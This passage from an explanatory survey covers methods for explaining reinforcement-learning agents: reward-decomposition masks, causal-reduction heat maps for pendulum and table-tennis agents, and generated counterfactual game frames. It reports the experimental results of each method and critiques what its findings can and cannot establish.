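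Q-Mask had an average error of 0.51, on a scale where Lu and colleagues count anything below 1 as good. R-Mask had an average error of 1.91, and its treasure mask let through some information about the monster. Yet R-Mask predicted the total reward almost perfectly. For a move onto the treasure, the correct treasure and monster components were 2 and 0, and R-Mask predicted 2.288 and −0.29, which add up to 1.998.

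The errors cancel because R-Mask learns only from the total reward. If it adds 0.3 to one component and subtracts 0.3 from the other, the total stays the same, so accurate reward predictions are weak evidence that the masks are right. In the Atari games, Lu and colleagues judged that the R-Mask pictures were clearer and had fewer irrelevant objects. But R-Mask did worse in the one problem with a known answer, so a clear picture is not good evidence that the masks are right either.

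Removing the highlighted object is a better check of what the agent's choice depends on. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) does this with objects highlighted by its own masks. In Seaquest, removing a shark changed the agent's action from moving down and firing to moving down and right. In the racing game Enduro, removing the cars on the left made the agent steer left instead of right. These examples show that the highlighted objects affected the agent's actions, but they don't show an effect on reward.

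A method with "causal" in its name still needs such a check. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the weights that its "causal attention" assigns to whole objects. In its pictures, the network that estimates value gives weight only to the object that yields the reward, such as a green button, while the network that chooses actions also gives some weight to other objects. Separate pictures for value and action are helpful, but attention weights can follow correlations, as they did with game time and supply depots in Build-Marine. Someone would still have to move or remove the button to confirm what it does.

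### One cause for a whole episode

Kekić and colleagues intervene from the start, by adding small random shifts to the agent's actions. Their method, nonlinear targeted causal reduction, learns two rules that together explain how the total reward responds:

- The summary rule turns all the states and actions of an episode into a single number, Z.
- The shift rule turns all the random shifts into the amount by which they move Z.

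A very simple causal model then connects Z to the reward: reward = α × Z + a constant + noise.

The two rules have to be consistent. We can predict the effect of some shifts by running the full simulation and then summarising the episode, or by applying the shift rule first and using only the simple model. Both approaches should give the same distribution of Z and of the reward.

For example, suppose that an episode has two actions and that the agent partly bases the second on the first:

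- A₂ = 0.5 × A₁ + noise
- reward = 3 × A₁ − A₂ + noise

Adding 1 to A₁ also raises A₂ by 0.5, so the reward rises by 2.5. Adding 1 to A₂ lowers the reward by 1. The right summary is Z = 3 × A₁ − A₂, and the right shift rule is 2.5 × (shift in A₁) − (shift in A₂). If we shift both actions by 1, both formulas give a reward increase of 1.5. The summary Z = A₁ would fail, because a shift in A₂ would change the reward without changing Z.

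In this example, the summary rule gives A₁ a weight of 3, its direct effect on the reward, while the shift rule gives it 2.5, its total effect. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the agent pushed harder needs the shift rule.

### When there is only one answer

Flexible rules can fit the same data in different ways, and a heat map would be of little use if one showing something different fitted equally well. Kekić and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. If a summary satisfies the consistency requirement exactly for every possible shift, no other summary does, except those that differ from it only in scale and starting point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

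The proof assumes that noise is additive, that the noise in the rewards is independent of the noise in the states and actions, and that Z has some effect on the reward. It also needs a technical condition on the shape of the noise, which a bell curve meets. The assumption that matters most in practice is that the shifts cover every variable in the summary. In the experiments with agents, the summary includes both states and actions, but the researchers shift only the actions, so the proof does not guarantee that their published heat maps are the only possible ones.

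Kekić and colleagues suspect that infinitely many summaries could fit if the shifts leave part of the range untested. To make strange solutions less likely, they push Z toward a bell curve. They also tested the method on ten artificial systems, each with nine possible causes and a known correct summary. The method found the correct summary, but they shifted all nine causes in those tests.

### Heat maps of time and value

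The resulting pictures look like saliency maps but have different axes. There is one heat map for each state feature and action, with time running from left to right and the variable's possible values from bottom to top. The colour shows how much each value at each time adds to or subtracts from Z. An episode traces a line across each map, and the summary adds up the contributions along all the lines.

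In the pendulum experiment, each episode lasted 200 steps. Kekić and colleagues shifted the agent's torque, or turning force, during the first 75 steps and measured the reward over the rest.

For the policy that did better clockwise than anticlockwise, the map of the pendulum's angle showed two separate paths, one linked with high reward and one with low reward. An older version of the method could not find this pattern because it gives each variable a single weight at each time step, which can show only whether higher values are better or worse on average.

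A second policy had trouble keeping the pendulum upright. The map of the shift rule showed that more negative torque would increase the reward, especially late in the shifted period. In the recorded episodes, the pendulum tended to tip over in the positive direction, and the agent then pushed it through a full turn to get it back up. More negative torque at the top would have held it in place. This is the clearest causal result in the paper because the researchers randomised the torque themselves, and the map shows which way to change it.

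The table-tennis robot has an arm with four joints and eight air-powered muscles. Besides the early swings and wide balls mentioned earlier, the maps link high reward to swinging the arm back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and low reward to balls that bounce close to the net. The researchers checked the findings about the ball against 400 misses, in which more balls passed above the racket than below, and more on the outer side than the inner side.

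### What these heat maps can hide

The map of the shift rule shows the effects of interventions on actions, because the researchers set the shifts at random. The maps of state features look similar, but the researchers never set a joint angle or a ball position directly, so a bright region in those maps shows only what tends to go with a higher Z.

The table-tennis maps could also show effects of a hit as if they were causes. An episode ends when the racket hits the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100, or at about step 125 to 135 if the robot misses. The method needs episodes of equal length, so Kekić and colleagues fill the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros. A row of zeros at step 110 therefore usually means that the robot hit the ball. A summary could use these zeros to predict the reward, although they result from the hit, just as a higher score on the Gopher scoreboard results from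 filling a hole. The main findings concern the swing and the ball's flight, but a reader should not treat colours after the moment of contact as causes.

The maps also cannot show how variables interact. The summary adds a separate contribution for each variable at each time, so the pendulum's angle has the same effect whatever its speed. But an upright pendulum that is nearly still is in a much better position than one passing the top at high speed. The maps for angle and speed can each be accurate on average and still mislead someone about a particular moment.

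The method needs a lot of data. For each policy, the researchers ran 100 episodes with each of 100,000 patterns of shifts, or 10 million episodes in all. Collecting them took about 3,400 hours of processor-core time for table tennis. Running that many episodes is practical in a simulator but hardly on a real robot.

The method of Kekić and colleagues cannot yet explain agents that see images, because a heat map of one pixel's brightness over time would mean nothing to a reader. They suggest first dividing the image into objects or using saliency maps to find the important parts. Agents that choose from a short list of actions also need a different kind of shift, because 0.1 cannot be added to an action such as "left". For these agents, Kekić and colleagues propose changing the numbers from which the policy draws its action.

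### Drawing a frame that would change the action

Researchers can also answer a "why not" question directly by showing a similar frame in which the agent would have acted differently. Saulières found only five methods that explain agents with counterfactual states.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generate such frames for Atari games:

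1. One network compresses the frame into 16 numbers. Training removes information about the agent's action from these numbers as far as possible.
2. A second network learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to draw whatever is relevant to the action.
3. To ask about another action, the program makes small changes to a compressed version of the agent's internal representation until that action becomes more likely.
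4. The second network draws a frame from the original 16 numbers and the new probabilities.

The viewer sees the original frame, the generated frame and a third picture that highlights the differences between them. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots in the original frame. In the generated frame, an enemy is missing and the agent moves right. This is easier to interpret than a bright enemy in a saliency map because it shows a specific change to the frame and the action that results.

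Some of the frames could not occur in the game. One Seaquest frame contains two submarines, although the player only ever has one. Saulières shows a Ms Pacman frame, made with the same method, in which the player's character is missing.

Olson and colleagues tested the generated frames with an agent that could not see its own ship. Of 30 people, 17 could tell this agent from a normal one after watching videos, and 27 could after also seeing the generated frames. Another group saw real frames in which the agent had acted differently, and its correct answers fell from 19 to 14. The real frames often differed from the original frame in too many ways to be useful.

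The method suited this fault because the ship never moved in the frames generated for the faulty agent. The researchers also used a stronger setting for this agent to make the changes more visible, so the difference between the two sets of pictures came partly from the setting.

### Does the new frame change the action?

The caption of a generated frame states which action the agent would take if it received that frame, and this is easy to check. *GANterfactual-RL* describes a newer method and tests both methods by giving their frames to the agents. The last column shows how often an action picked at random would match the target.

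| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | Newer method | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, prefers blue ghosts | 28% | 59% | 20% |
| Pacman, prefers power pills | 20% | 49% | 20% |
| Pacman, avoids ghosts | 20% | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% | 17% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 17% | 53% | 17% |

Most of the older method's captions were therefore false, and its success rate was close to chance for four of the five agents. The test design may partly explain this. The agents normally receive four successive frames, which show how things are moving, but the test gave them four copies of the generated frame, so nothing appeared to move. The newer method was tested the same way and did much better.

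These failures are consistent with the success of Olson and colleagues' participants. Pictures can be wrong about what would change the agent's action and still show that it ignores its ship, as long as the ship stays the same in every picture.

The newer method sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then trains a network to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another, much like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. The new frame has to look real, resemble frames in which the agent takes the target action, and keep enough of the original for the network to turn it back. The method also balances the groups and removes duplicate frames. Without these steps, the success rate for the first Pacman agent fell from 59% to 45%.

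Sorting frames by action can confuse correlation with cause, because frames in which Pacman turns left may differ from the others in many ways, only some of which made the agent turn left. If the new frame moves Pacman and also removes a ghost, a viewer cannot tell which change mattered. Making each change separately and rerunning the agent would show this. Even a frame that passes every test is only one of many that could change the action, and it does not show how much reward the change would gain or lose.

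In Huber's experiment with edited pictures, people who saw the newer frames averaged 1.65 correct answers out of 3 about the agents' strategies, compared with 0.80 for people who saw none. But they were no more satisfied, and some complained about errors in the pictures.

### Showing the world the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that draws counterfactual states. The agent has a learned world model that predicts what each action will lead to. A second model, trained on the same experience in reverse, predicts the previous state from an action and its result. When a user asks why the agent did not take some action, the reverse model draws the state that should have come before that action.

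The researchers tested this with agents that made coffee from odd ingredients in a simple two-dimensional world. In each of four scenarios, they had moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed or took a roundabout route. Seventy people tried to identify what had changed. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and about half also saw the state the agent had expected at each of those moments. Those who saw the expected states were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. They also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

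The success depended heavily on the setting. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in one fixed layout, so that any change would confuse it. The agent's models were also trained only on that layout and would tend to draw it even after a change. Viewers could then find the answer by spotting the difference between two pictures. When the missing object was not essential to the recipe, the task was harder, and only 27% of viewers with the extra pictures found the cause, compared with 3% of the others.

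The reasoning also has a gap, because the reverse model learns which states lead to a given result through a given action but not whether the agent would choose that action in the state it draws. Singh and colleagues present the picture as a state in which the agent would have done what the user wanted, but they do not report testing the agent in that state. An agent trained in varied surroundings could also reach the same result from many states, and a single drawing would show only one of them.

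*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far used counterfactual explanations of agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. But edited pictures are already useful for testing more complex systems. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) examines driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. The paper edits the camera images to remove an object the model named as important, reruns the model and measures how far the planned path moves. It reports this movement relative to the effect of blanking the camera, so a reader can tell a large response from a small one.
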